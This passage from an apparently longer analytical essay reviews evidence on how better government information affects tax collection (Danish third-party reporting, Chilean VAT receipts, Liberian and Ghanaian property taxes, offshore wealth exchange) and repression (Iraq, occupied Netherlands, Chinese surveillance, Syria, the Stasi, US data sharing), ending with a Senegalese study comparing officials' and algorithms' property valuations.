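Someone who cares only about money will hide income in the first two rows and pay in the third. A government with perfect records but no bailiffs is in much the same position as one with plenty of bailiffs but no records. Real people also pay out of duty or habit, so the figures overstate how calculating they are. Still, the example suggests the evidence should show better information raising a lot of revenue where enforcement is already strong and very little where it is weak.

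### Employers in Denmark and receipts in Chile

Denmark has strong tax enforcement. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to random members of both groups.

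The results depended on third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, gives the tax office information about the taxpayer. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties had reported and substantial on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, almost all of which was already declared.

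This is the strongest case that information is enough by itself, since the office did not need to threaten anyone to get honest figures for wages. But everyone in the experiment lived under a tax authority that could compare an employer's report with a worker's return and collect any unpaid tax. The experiment varied the chance of an audit but not the authority's power to collect, so it cannot show how well third-party reports would work without that power.

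Third-party reporting also depends on how people earn their living. A worker and an employer could agree to hide part of a wage, but this is hard to keep secret in a firm with hundreds of staff. The informal sector, which leaves few records, averages about 40% of the economy in developing countries, according to figures cited by Pomeranz (2015) in *No Taxation without Information*. She studied value-added tax in Chile, where only part of each firm's business leaves a record.

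Chilean firms pay 19% on the difference between their sales and their costs. A baker who buys flour for 1,000 pesos and sells the bread for 3,000 owes 570 pesos on her sales, but can deduct 190 for the flour if the miller gave her a receipt. This gives her a reason to insist on one, which leaves evidence of the miller's sale in her books. Her customers can't deduct anything, so they have no reason to ask for receipts, and she can more safely leave those sales off her tax return.

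In Pomeranz's experiment with 445,734 firms, the tax authority sent letters to about 102,000, chosen at random, suggesting that they were more likely to be audited. The median firm's tax payments rose by 7.6% over the next four months. Smaller groups received a letter about the moral case for paying or one with irrelevant information, and neither had a comparable effect, so the threat of an audit caused the increase.

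She then looked at firms that sold to both businesses and consumers. The letters made these firms 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher sales to consumers than a year earlier. Declared sales to other businesses hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that firms were already declaring most of those sales, because any they left out could be found in their customers' books.

Pomeranz considers it misleading to call value-added tax "self-enforcing", as tax specialists often do. Chilean firms already had receipts, but these had little effect until someone seemed likely to read them. Most firms kept their records in handwritten books, which the authority could inspect only during an audit. In another experiment, Pomeranz took 5,600 very small firms that officials suspected of evasion and had the authority warn half of them of a coming audit. The warned firms' suppliers began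 to pay more tax, but their business customers did not. An inspector was about to see the receipts for the firms' purchases, which implicated the suppliers.

Her finding suggests a plausible role for AI, because software could read and compare every firm's books without waiting for an audit. It could also extend the trail to final sales if shoppers paid electronically. Some governments already try to do this in other ways, such as lotteries that use shoppers' receipts as tickets.

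### Property taxes in Liberia and Ghana

Officials in many poorer countries do not know who owns which building. Liberia put its property records into a digital database, which Okunogbe used in *Becoming Legible to the State* to test how owners react when they learn that the state can identify them. Some tax notices included the owner's name and a photograph of the property.

These details raised the share of owners who paid from 2% to over 8% when the notice also explained the penalties for not paying. Without that explanation, showing owners that the government had identified their house had no measurable effect. In another experiment, Okunogbe found that owners who had still not paid were more likely to pay after a signal that the government would pursue them.

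The clearest evidence against the simple form of the fourth premise comes from Liberia. Officials there could identify the asset and its owner and said so, but that alone did not bring in more money. Even when they added the threat, more than nine in ten owners did not pay.

In Ghana, information raised revenue without any new threat. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in a municipality where many properties have no proper address and collectors struggle to find them. Half of the collectors, chosen at random, used tablets with software that helped them locate each property, while the rest kept the old manual system. The collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills and collected 103% more tax than the others, or about 60% more per bill.

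The software showed collectors where buildings were, which explains the extra bills but not the rest of the increase. Dzansi and colleagues conclude in the International Growth Centre's version, *Technology and tax capacity*, that collectors used the time they saved to concentrate on owners who were more likely to pay. So some of the most valuable information was never in the database, and the collectors who asked for the money gathered it on doorsteps. The tablets made an existing collection system more productive, but this doesn't show that information would help a government collect more tax without one.

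Local knowledge also helped with tax collection in Kananga, a Congolese city where the government tried using city chiefs as collectors. The chiefs raised more than state agents did because they knew more about potential taxpayers, according to VoxDev's *Tax capacity*. But a government that relies on chiefs depends on people who know things it doesn't. Good records might free it from that dependence, as land registers once did for kings, although the Ghanaian results suggest that somebody would still have to visit the houses.

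Employers' reports, receipts, photographs and maps were enough for these four governments to raise more revenue without AI. Language models may make such information cheaper to gather, but how much revenue a government gains will still depend on what happens after it finds the asset.

### Wealth held abroad

Most tax offices used to be unable to reach money in foreign banks, however good their records at home were. An official who suspected that a resident had a Swiss account generally had to send the Swiss government a specific request with evidence, and that government had little interest in helping.

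In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, banks establish where each customer is resident for tax. Every year they report the balance and income of foreign residents' accounts to their own government, which passes the information to the country where the customer is resident. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions take part. The United States does not, although its own law requires foreign banks to report on American customers.

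The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated the effect in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*. Households still held financial wealth worth about 10% of world output in tax havens, roughly the same as a decade earlier, but tax evasion on this wealth had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years. In the Observatory's central estimate, about a quarter of the wealth still escaped tax. These figures rest on assumptions about how well banks and their customers comply, because hidden wealth can't be observed directly. If the figures are roughly right, third-party reporting reduced evasion on foreign accounts somewhat as it had on Danish wages.

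The standard covers financial accounts but not houses or land, so owners could avoid it by moving their money into property. Jeanne Bomare and Ségolène Le Guern Herry studied purchases of British property through companies in tax havens and estimated that between £16 billion and £19 billion went into British property from 2013 to 2016 in response to the new reporting rules. They also estimated that about a quarter of the money that left tax havens because of the standard went into property worldwide.

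Anyone can walk past a house in London and estimate its price, but the tax office in another country lacks the name of the person behind the company that owns it. Liberia's notices worked by linking a photograph of a building to a name, and that link is often missing for some of the most expensive houses in the world. The OECD has since drawn up an agreement under which governments can exchange the property records they already hold, which will help only where those records identify the real owner. Some governments plan to begin exchanging them by 2029 or 2030.

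Crypto-assets were another gap, because people could hold them without a bank. Under the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, exchanges and brokers must identify their customers and report their yearly transactions. The rules took effect in Britain and the European Union on 1 January 2026, and the first governments are due to exchange the information in 2027, so no one has measured the effect yet. The framework relies on companies to report, so someone who keeps crypto-assets in a private wallet and never trades them through a company may leave records on a public ledger with no name attached.

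Each time, governments have caught up by finding an intermediary who already knew the owner, such as an employer, a bank or an exchange. Much of the work has been diplomatic. Switzerland's banks always knew who their customers were, but Switzerland shared that information only after other governments, led by the United States, put enough pressure on it.

### Elected governments and rich taxpayers

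A government's knowledge of people's wealth does not by itself lead to autocracy. Denmark's tax office knows nearly everyone's wages in advance, and voters can still remove the government that spends the money. Chile, Liberia and Ghana also had elected governments when researchers worked with their tax authorities. These studies show that information can raise revenue where rulers need consent, but they do not test whether the extra revenue makes consent less necessary. Stasavage's account of Europe, where assemblies were well established before strong tax offices, would predict that Denmark could have both a strong assembly and a strong tax office.

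Exchanging bank data has also mainly affected the rich. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) compared Scandinavian tax returns with leaked bank records and confessions under tax amnesties. The richest 0.01% of households owned about half of the wealth hidden abroad. Wage-earners whose employers reported all their pay already had few opportunities to evade tax, so better information about foreign accounts brought the very rich closer to the same position. If private fortunes are a source of political power, using this information to tax them disperses power as well as raising money.

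Other gains have come from people with much less. In Chile, small firms responded more strongly to the audit letters than large ones, partly because more of their sales went to consumers and left no record. A government that used AI to read every shopkeeper's payments would put more pressure on small traders, but it might do nothing about a multinational whose profits are visible but legally located in another country. Coyle regards the loss of national tax revenue to large technology companies as a measure of how much power they have gained over states. With these companies, a government may have less trouble finding the profits than establishing a right to tax them.

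Autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia also take part in the exchange of bank data, and a government that learns where a critic keeps his savings could use the information for something other than tax. The rules require confidentiality and allow a country to stop sending data to a partner that breaks them. Switzerland suspended its exchange with Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A critic may have no independent court at home, so his protection depends on the foreign government that sends the records.

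## When knowing about behaviour lets a government punish it

Foreign bank records could help a government pressure a critic, but only if it already knows who its critics are. The fourth premise covers this kind of knowledge too, since a government that can see what people do may be able to make them obey by punishing them.

Opponents usually keep quiet, so most rulers have only a vague idea of who would join a revolt. They can punish everyone in the village or ethnic group the opposition seems to come from. Or they can spend money on the whole population, for example on pensions and clinics, hoping that few will follow the organisers. A ruler who knows the organisers' names can arrest a few dozen people instead, which is far cheaper.

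### Punishing a village or a person

Accurate punishment also deters people better. Suppose an army knows which villages rebels come from but not who they are, so it punishes three villagers in ten at random. A loyal villager is then just as likely to be punished as a rebel, and may join the rebels for protection. With better lists of names, the army can target rebels more accurately, so staying loyal makes a villager less likely to be punished.

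| What the army knows | Risk of punishment for a loyal villager | Risk for a rebel | Extra risk from rebelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which villages the rebels come from | 30% | 30% | None |
| Names, with many mistakes | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Names, with few mistakes | 1% | 60% | 59 points |

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq punished some groups much more precisely than others. Lisa Blaydes, in *State of Repression* (2018), studied the ruling Ba'th Party's files, which were removed from its headquarters after the American invasion of 2003. According to a 2025 review on the blog Musings on Iraq, she argues that the state used more nuanced repression against the parts of society it could easily penetrate, and collective punishment against those it struggled to penetrate.

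The Kurdish north was an extreme case. Much of it is mountainous, and rebels controlled parts of the countryside. During the Anfal campaign of 1988, the army declared large rural areas off limits and treated anyone still living there as an enemy. Human Rights Watch estimated that government forces killed between 50,000 and 100,000 Kurds.

Blaydes argues that collective punishment reinforced the divisions between Iraq's groups. People who suffered for belonging to a group had more reason to identify with it, so the government's ignorance helped create the opposition it feared. But it is hard to tell how much of the punishment resulted from ignorance. Armed rebels, some allied with Iran during its war with Iraq, also operated in the areas that officials could not penetrate, and the army might have attacked those areas even with a perfect list of names.

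A comparison of Communist Bulgaria with Iraq provides a little evidence. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2020) cites research by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon, who found that Bulgaria's secret police gathered much more detailed information on individuals than Iraq's did. In Bulgaria, surveillance and targeted repression replaced mass repression.

A government that has a list of its opponents can punish them without imprisoning them. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed the names to officials in an easy-to-use computer program. Xu reports that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

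### Population registers in the occupied Netherlands

In the Netherlands under German occupation, better information made the persecution of a whole group more thorough, although the Iraqi and Bulgarian cases might suggest that it makes repression narrower.

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card for every resident that recorded their religion. When someone moved, their card was sent to the new municipality. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did so, and ignoring the order was dangerous because officials could check the new lists against the old cards. A Dutch civil servant, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and officials stamped a "J" on the cards of Jews.

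About three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Germans classed as fully Jewish died. The share was about 40% in Belgium and a quarter in France, where officials had poorer records. But the Netherlands also differed in having a German civilian administration with strong SS influence, a cooperative civil service and no border with a neutral country. Survival rates also varied a great deal between Dutch towns, although they all kept the same kind of register.

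In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry. They destroyed only a fraction of the cards, and the deportation trains had already been running for eight months. The Germans executed twelve people for the attack.

The register gave officials the names and addresses of individuals, but officials used it to find people by ancestry, regardless of what they had done. Precise records lead to selective punishment only if the ruler wants to be selective. The people who filled in the religion column before the war did not intend it to be used this way.

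### Surveillance and political arrests in Chinese counties

Xu tested whether a government that can identify its opponents switches from buying support to making arrests. His theory divides opponents into radicals, who might organise a protest, and moderates, who might join one. A dictator who can't tell them apart spends money on everyone, because this wins over enough moderates to isolate the radicals. Once he can find the radicals, he can lock them up and spend less on the rest. In this theory, the dictator funds clinics and pensions partly because he doesn't know who his opponents are, much as the bonus in the farming model was paid because it was unclear who had worked hard.

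China's Golden Shield Project was a suitable test because the police completed it at different times in different places. The first phase, finished in 2005, connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police list booked a train ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012.

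Xu compared changes over time in places that had completed a phase with changes in places that had not. He used budgets from 1994 to 2007 to study the first phase, and a list of political prisoners from 2006 to 2017 to study the cameras.

| Outcome | Phase of the project | Difference where the system was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
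| Political prisoners per county each year | Second | 0.08 to 0.10 more, against an average of 0.13 |
| Welfare spending per county | First | About 31 million yuan lower |
| Agriculture spending per county | First | About 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending per county | First | No clear difference |
| Hospital beds | Second | 2.4% fewer |
| School pupils | Second | No clear difference |

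The lower figures for welfare, agriculture and hospital beds reflect slower growth than elsewhere, and Xu does not describe them as cuts. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the money for the police did not simply come out of these budgets.

The results fit the theory, but the measures are rough. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing. The prisoner list comes from an American congressional commission that relies on human rights groups, and only 4,531 of its cases are usable. The average county had about half a million people and 1.5 recorded political arrests in twelve years, so even a doubling would mean very few known cases. The budget data end only two years after the first phase was complete.

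The cameras' apparent effect did not last. By 2017 the pilot counties and the others had similar numbers of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether police software reduces unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats that the news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from facial-recognition companies between 2013 and 2019.

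One study found that police forces bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after local unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Simply comparing protest levels between places with more and less facial recognition is therefore misleading, because places with more of it tend to have had more protests already.

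The economists therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain. On days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, the weather in a prefecture (an administrative area of several counties) helped predict whether unrest would happen there too. They then tested whether weather that normally encouraged unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by about half or more where police had also bought high-resolution cameras.

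Cameras without the software had no such effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals. This makes it less likely that the result is simply due to some places being richer or better run. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol.

This is the most direct evidence that AI has helped a government to control protest, but it has limitations. In the simplest version of the test, the main result is only weakly significant. News reports may miss unrest where control is tightest, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. The study also measures events rather than punishments, so it doesn't show whether police identified and detained the organisers or people stayed at home because they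 saw the cameras. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

Both Chinese studies describe older technology. The Golden Shield software searched the internet for keywords, and the facial recognition in the later study could identify people in a crowd but not read their messages to friends.

### Internet access and killings in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, the government spied on internet users and cut off their connections. Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that surveillance and shutdowns went with different kinds of violence. An open connection let the security services learn whom to target, particularly in areas they did not fully control. Cutting the connection made it harder for the opposition to organise, but deprived the government of intelligence.

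Gohdes compared internet access in Syria's 14 governorates with records of killings by government forces. The data included more than 65,000 lethal attacks between 2013 and 2015, according to *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020). In an early analysis she presented at a hackers' conference, about one in four killings was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access (Gohdes, 2014).

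*Repression in the Digital Age* (CPH Tech Policy Brief, 2024), Gohdes's summary of her later book, adds that online surveillance mattered less where the government had soldiers and informers on the ground. This supports her explanation, since a government with local informers has less need to read people's messages.

However, the Syrian government chose when to cut the connection, and often did so before a military offensive. Offensives kill people indiscriminately whether or not anyone can get online, so the lack of intelligence may not have caused the difference in the mix of violence. Even in the governorates with full access, about three killings in four were untargeted.

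### What informers cost East Germany

Before digital surveillance, governments mostly had to recruit people to watch other people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, or more than one for every hundred inhabitants.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2020), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how the places with the most Stasi informers fared after reunification. The Stasi's district offices had some freedom to decide how many informers to use, so otherwise similar counties on either side of a district border could have quite different numbers. The economists used this variation from the 1980s to estimate the effect of spying, because the Stasi might have recruited more heavily in places that were already troubled.

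More spying led to lower trust in other people and in institutions, even after the Stasi had gone. It also led to lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), found that more people moved away from the counties with more spying throughout the 1990s and 2000s, so some of the later economic difference may reflect who left and who stayed.

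These harms are relevant to the fourth premise because they limited how much a government could know without doing itself too much damage. When people suspect their colleagues, they share less information with them and are less likely to start a business together. A ruler who taxes the economy therefore loses some revenue too.

Digital surveillance may avoid part of this cost, because people reported by a camera don't have to wonder which neighbour did it. The abstract of a talk by Xu, in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), compares digital surveillance with surveillance by people, using experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin port explosion. Both kinds discouraged political participation. Xu argues that because digital surveillance is less intrusive, a government can expand it without much resistance.

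More recent research suggests that this acceptance has limits. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 people in total. They asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places, and told some participants more than others about the state's wish to control people. They argue that people weigh each measure's risks against its benefits, so someone who accepts a street camera may still object to something more intrusive. Some participants may have been careful about what they said, though, because they were answering questions about surveillance in an autocracy.

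Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they start to regulate their own behaviour and watch one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of breaking a rule. If so, a government that watches everyone has to keep punishing some people to maintain compliance.

### How fear hides information from rulers

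A ruler who punishes dissent gives people a reason to hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called misrepresenting in public what one wants in private "preference falsification". As people become more afraid of the ruler, he can learn less from what they say, so a government could spend heavily on surveillance and end up understanding its population less well.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, measured how much people hide their opposition to the Chinese Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the party. The researchers then used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. One group sees only harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average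 and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive statement. With this method, measured support for the party fell to between 50% and 70%.

Officials also hide things from their superiors. In 1958, Chinese officials were under pressure to show that collective farming was succeeding. Grain was as easy to count as before, but the people who counted it were afraid to tell the truth, and officials reported a harvest of about 375 million tonnes when the real figure was around 200 million. The state took its share based on the inflated reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

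Xu accepts that preventive arrests could make the information problem worse over time. He suggests that this gives governments a reason to keep most arrests quiet and publicise only a few as a warning. But quiet arrests frighten fewer people, so a government has to choose between deterring people and learning what they think.

### Whether software can read what people conceal

People can hide their opinions in a survey more easily than they can hide their actions in daily life. The petitioner on her way to Beijing could tell interviewers that she was satisfied with the government, but she still had to buy a train ticket, which left a record. People who organise a protest have to contact one another and meet somewhere. If they avoid everything that leaves a record, the police may not find them, but they will struggle to recruit anyone.

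Language models can extend this kind of surveillance to private conversations. The Stasi needed a person to read each letter or listen to each telephone call, so it had to choose its targets in advance. Software can read everyone's messages and pass on only the few that look suspicious. It can also identify anonymous writers cheaply, as the experiment with Hacker News users showed. Encryption still protects messages as they travel between phones, but the police can read them if they get into one of the phones or make the company hand over the text.

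Governments can treat concealment as a sign of guilt. In Xinjiang, China, police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that it treated people as suspicious for, among other things, using too much electricity or having a phone that had gone "off-grid". Treating a disconnected phone as suspicious makes it harder to hide, but it also raises the number of false alarms, because many people switch off their phones for innocent reasons.

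None of this lets a ruler predict how many people would join a protest once it had started. People who dislike the government but don't plan to act leave little evidence of their opinion, yet in a crisis they may all change their behaviour within days. Surveillance is therefore probably better at finding organisers than at measuring discontent, and East Germany's government fell despite its informers.

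Software that detects opposition also has to be trained on examples of it, and frightened people provide few. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". Using data on Chinese censorship, he found that AI was less accurate at recognising forbidden content where there had already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people began to reveal what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

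Modern language models learn from text from around the world, including criticism of China's government written freely abroad, so this problem may affect them less than software trained only on censored text. They could probably recognise veiled criticism that a keyword search would miss, but they cannot detect an opinion that someone has never expressed or acted on.

Automated records may also reduce a ruler's dependence on reports from officials, who may exaggerate to please their superiors. But officials still decide which records to collect, whom to put on a watch list and what to report about the results. A local police chief whose promotion depends on the number of threats he finds can lower the software's threshold for flagging a threat until it flags enough of them.

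### Surveillance in China

Chinese authorities use software alongside people rather than in place of them. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how digital technology merged with grassroots organisations between 2012 and 2020, while the party tightened censorship and its control of civil society. Members of these organisations reach homes and stairwells that cameras do not cover, and someone has to visit in person when the software raises an alarm.

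According to a leaked government bulletin, Xinjiang's surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four southern areas of the region during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and criminally detained another 706. The platform identified individuals, but police used it on a population they already treated as suspect, mainly Uyghurs. As in the Netherlands, lists of individuals made it easier to punish a group.

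China has continued to link people's records since then. In July 2025 a national online identity service took effect, with the Ministry of Public Security among the agencies responsible for it. People who sign up, which is officially voluntary, can log in to websites with a code that hides their name from the company, but the state can still connect the code to them.

### Linked federal records in the United States

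Democratic governments use some of the same techniques. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including Xinjiang's platform, British facial-recognition vans and American number-plate readers. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ significantly between political systems. The features included the reuse of administrative records for law enforcement and political punishment, and human oversight that existed formally but that users ignored. The study chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so it shows that these features can occur in a democracy but not how common they are.

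United States law has long treated linked records as a danger. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI State is a Surveillance State*, traces this to a Nixon-era committee that examined computer databases. The committee warned against "dragnet behavior", which meant screening a whole population to find a few people with particular characteristics. Its principles shaped the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how federal agencies share personal records but has many exceptions.

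President Trump moved in the opposite direction on 20 March 2025, with an executive order to eliminate "information silos". Citing waste and fraud, he told agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and to seek full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Shortly before the order, Salvaggio had argued that the search for fraud was becoming a justification for surveillance, and that people who fear an audit or the loss of a benefit will be more careful about what they say.

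Tax records became the clearest test of whether one agency's information would help another punish people. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long promised to keep their details confidential. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000, less than 4%.

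A government that uses tax records to punish people may become worse at both taxing and punishing them, because some people may try to stay out of the records. Immigrants who think a tax return will lead ICE to their home have a strong reason to stop filing, or to work for cash. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that the agreement could cost the government roughly $300 billion in tax over ten years, though the figure depends on a guess about how many people would stop paying.

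Courts have disagreed about how much sharing the law allows. In March 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to block DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, from Treasury records. Salvaggio reports that she found an increased risk of a data breach did not justify an order. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued.

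The result was different once the IRS had handed over the tax records. In November 2025 Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the IRS had probably broken the law on taxpayer confidentiality, and she blocked further sharing. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to use the addresses it had already received. Later that month, however, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement itself.

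The government has also used information about people's speech. Salvaggio describes how it planned to find supporters of terrorism by analysing foreign nationals' social media accounts with AI, and soon afterwards arrested Mahmoud Khalil, who had mediated between protesters and Columbia University. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizen students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. By then some of those students and academics had spent weeks or months in detention.

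## Who gains power: the centre, its officials or technology firms

When the American tax office gave taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers, some power over those taxpayers moved from one agency to the other. The fifth premise is that better information benefits a few people at everyone else's expense, but it does not specify who those people are. A president, a provincial tax inspector and a software supplier may all learn more about the same household, and each can use that knowledge against the others.

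### A king who cannot check his governors

Mayshar and colleagues extended their farming model by adding a governor, who collects a district's taxes and passes them on to a king. The governor knows whether the district had a good year but the king doesn't, so the governor can report a bad year and keep the difference.

As in the farming model, the king gets an imperfect signal and can use bonuses and threats. He pays governors a bonus for reporting a good year and can dismiss any who report a bad year when the signal indicates a good one.

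Suppose a district yields 100 units of revenue in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and half of all years are good. The governor values next year's income at 80% of this year's, and replacing a governor costs the king 100 units. The economists' formulas then give these results.

| Accuracy of the king's signal | What the governor keeps in a good year | Yearly chance that an honest governor loses his post | Governor's average income | King's average income |
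|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | None | 30 | 40 |
| 70% | 60 | None | 30 | 40 |
| 80% | 28 | 10% | 14 | 46 |
| 90% | 24 | 5% | 12 | 53 |
| 100% | 20 | None | 10 | 60 |

When the signal is right less than about 71% of the time, the king does best by never dismissing anyone. He then receives 40 units every year, and the governor is in effect an independent lord. Above that accuracy, the governor's income falls by more than half. The farmers pay the same in every row, because the amount the governor takes from them depends on what he can see, not what the king can. Power can therefore become more concentrated within a government without any change for its subjects.

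The opposite can happen if only the governor's information improves. He can then take more from the farmers, and if the king is still guessing, the governor keeps the gain.

### Egypt and Mesopotamia

Mayshar and colleagues use the model to explain why Egypt became a single state while Mesopotamia remained divided for most of its early history. In Egypt the same flood watered the whole Nile valley, so harvests were similar from one district to the next. Officials recorded the height of the flood from the third millennium BCE, and the king could use it to estimate what each district should deliver. In the early Old Kingdom, the king could revoke a governor's appointment, and governors did not pass their posts on to their sons. Egypt's cities stopped building walls after unification and became little more than administrative centres.

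In southern Mesopotamia the rivers were low when farmers needed water and high when the crops were ripe, so farming depended on canals, and there was too little water for all the land. The leading families of each city controlled the canals and knew the condition of the fields, whereas a distant conqueror did not. According to the economists, this let the families dominate their tenants and also resist outside kings. Sargon of Akkad united the region in about 2350 BCE, but he left the old rulers of the conquered cities in place beside his own officials, and his state lasted less than two centuries. A later state based at Ur lasted about a century.

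Farming in northern Mesopotamia relied on rain. Rainfall and the land both varied from place to place, so even local lords had trouble judging a harvest. Each main settlement controlled the land within about five kilometres, and many families owned the fields they worked.

Historians could question parts of this account. The evidence that Egyptian governments used the flood to set each district's tax comes from the Middle Ages, and the economists only conjecture that the pharaohs did the same. In southern Mesopotamia, the families who ran the canals could cut off a farmer's water. The model treats this control as a form of transparency, so it can't show whether the families kept power through that threat or through information.

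Transport is another possible explanation. Boats carried grain cheaply in Egypt and southern Mesopotamia, but northern rulers had to move it overland. The archaeologist Tony Wilkinson explained the five-kilometre limit partly by how far people could travel and return in a day. He also thought no northern centre was strong enough to dominate the others. The economists reply that one city would eventually have won a war anyway, but could not have built a larger state because it couldn't keep collecting revenue from the land it conquered.

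Egypt's later history also fits the theory poorly. By the end of the Old Kingdom some governors had made their posts hereditary, and the central state then broke up for more than a century. The Nile was as easy to measure as before, so being able to measure it did not guarantee that a king could control his governors.

Thilo Huning and Fabian Wahl, cited by Mayshar and colleagues, found that medieval German territories were larger where soil quality was more uniform and rulers could judge harvests more easily. Land productivity had no significant effect on the size of the city-states. Uniform land may also have been easier to conquer, so rulers' knowledge of harvests may not explain the whole difference.

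### Software and officials in Senegal

Chinese emperors weakened their governors by rotating officials between posts. The economic historian Debin Ma argues that this stopped officials from building up local knowledge that the capital lacked. But an official who keeps moving also knows less about the place he governs. Software could spare a government the choice between weak officials and well-informed ones if it gave the centre information that did not pass through local officials.

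Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared two ways of valuing property for tax in Dakar, the capital of Senegal. The country taxes property on the rent it earns or could earn, but most rental agreements are informal and the government has no reliable record of rents. During a census of about 41,600 properties, the tax authority randomly assigned one method to each neighbourhood. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials estimated each property's rent themselves, after speaking to the occupants if they could. In the other half, they recorded eighteen features visible from the street, such as the type of fence and the condition of the walls. A statistical formula then calculated a value from these features, the property's location and satellite measurements. The officials never saw that value.

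The researchers also tried a simpler formula that used none of the officials' observations. They compared all three methods with valuations by licensed assessors, whom the government cannot afford to send everywhere because they charge ten times as much per day as its own field staff.

The first formula reduced the average error by 45% compared with the officials' estimates, and the simpler one by 56%. The simpler formula did better because officials had recorded some of the features wrongly. About a third of the variation in the errors in officials' estimates depended on which official had visited.

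The officials' errors favoured the rich. By law, the most expensive fifth of properties should have faced an effective tax rate of 8.6%. The officials' valuations implied a rate of only 1.7%, below the 3.8% for the cheapest fifth. The formulas raised the rate for the most expensive properties to 5.2% and 6.6%.

Officials undervalued expensive properties because they didn't know what those houses were worth. Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign of bribery. When they showed officials photographs of properties, so that nobody could gain from a low estimate, the officials still undervalued the expensive ones in the same way.

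This makes Dakar's officials very different from the governor in the model. They were temporary employees with four days of training, who had the power to choose a property's value but little special knowledge. The government lost almost nothing by taking that power away. The exception was the cheapest fifth of properties, where officials were less likely than the formula to set a value too high, and did particularly well when they had met the owner. The researchers suggest leaving those properties to officials.

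The ministry took control over valuations away from its field staff, and the tax became fairer. In surveys, property owners did not object to the formula, and they slightly preferred it once they learned that it treated people more equally. Centralising a decision can therefore reduce the advantages that wealthy people had gained from officials' ignorance.

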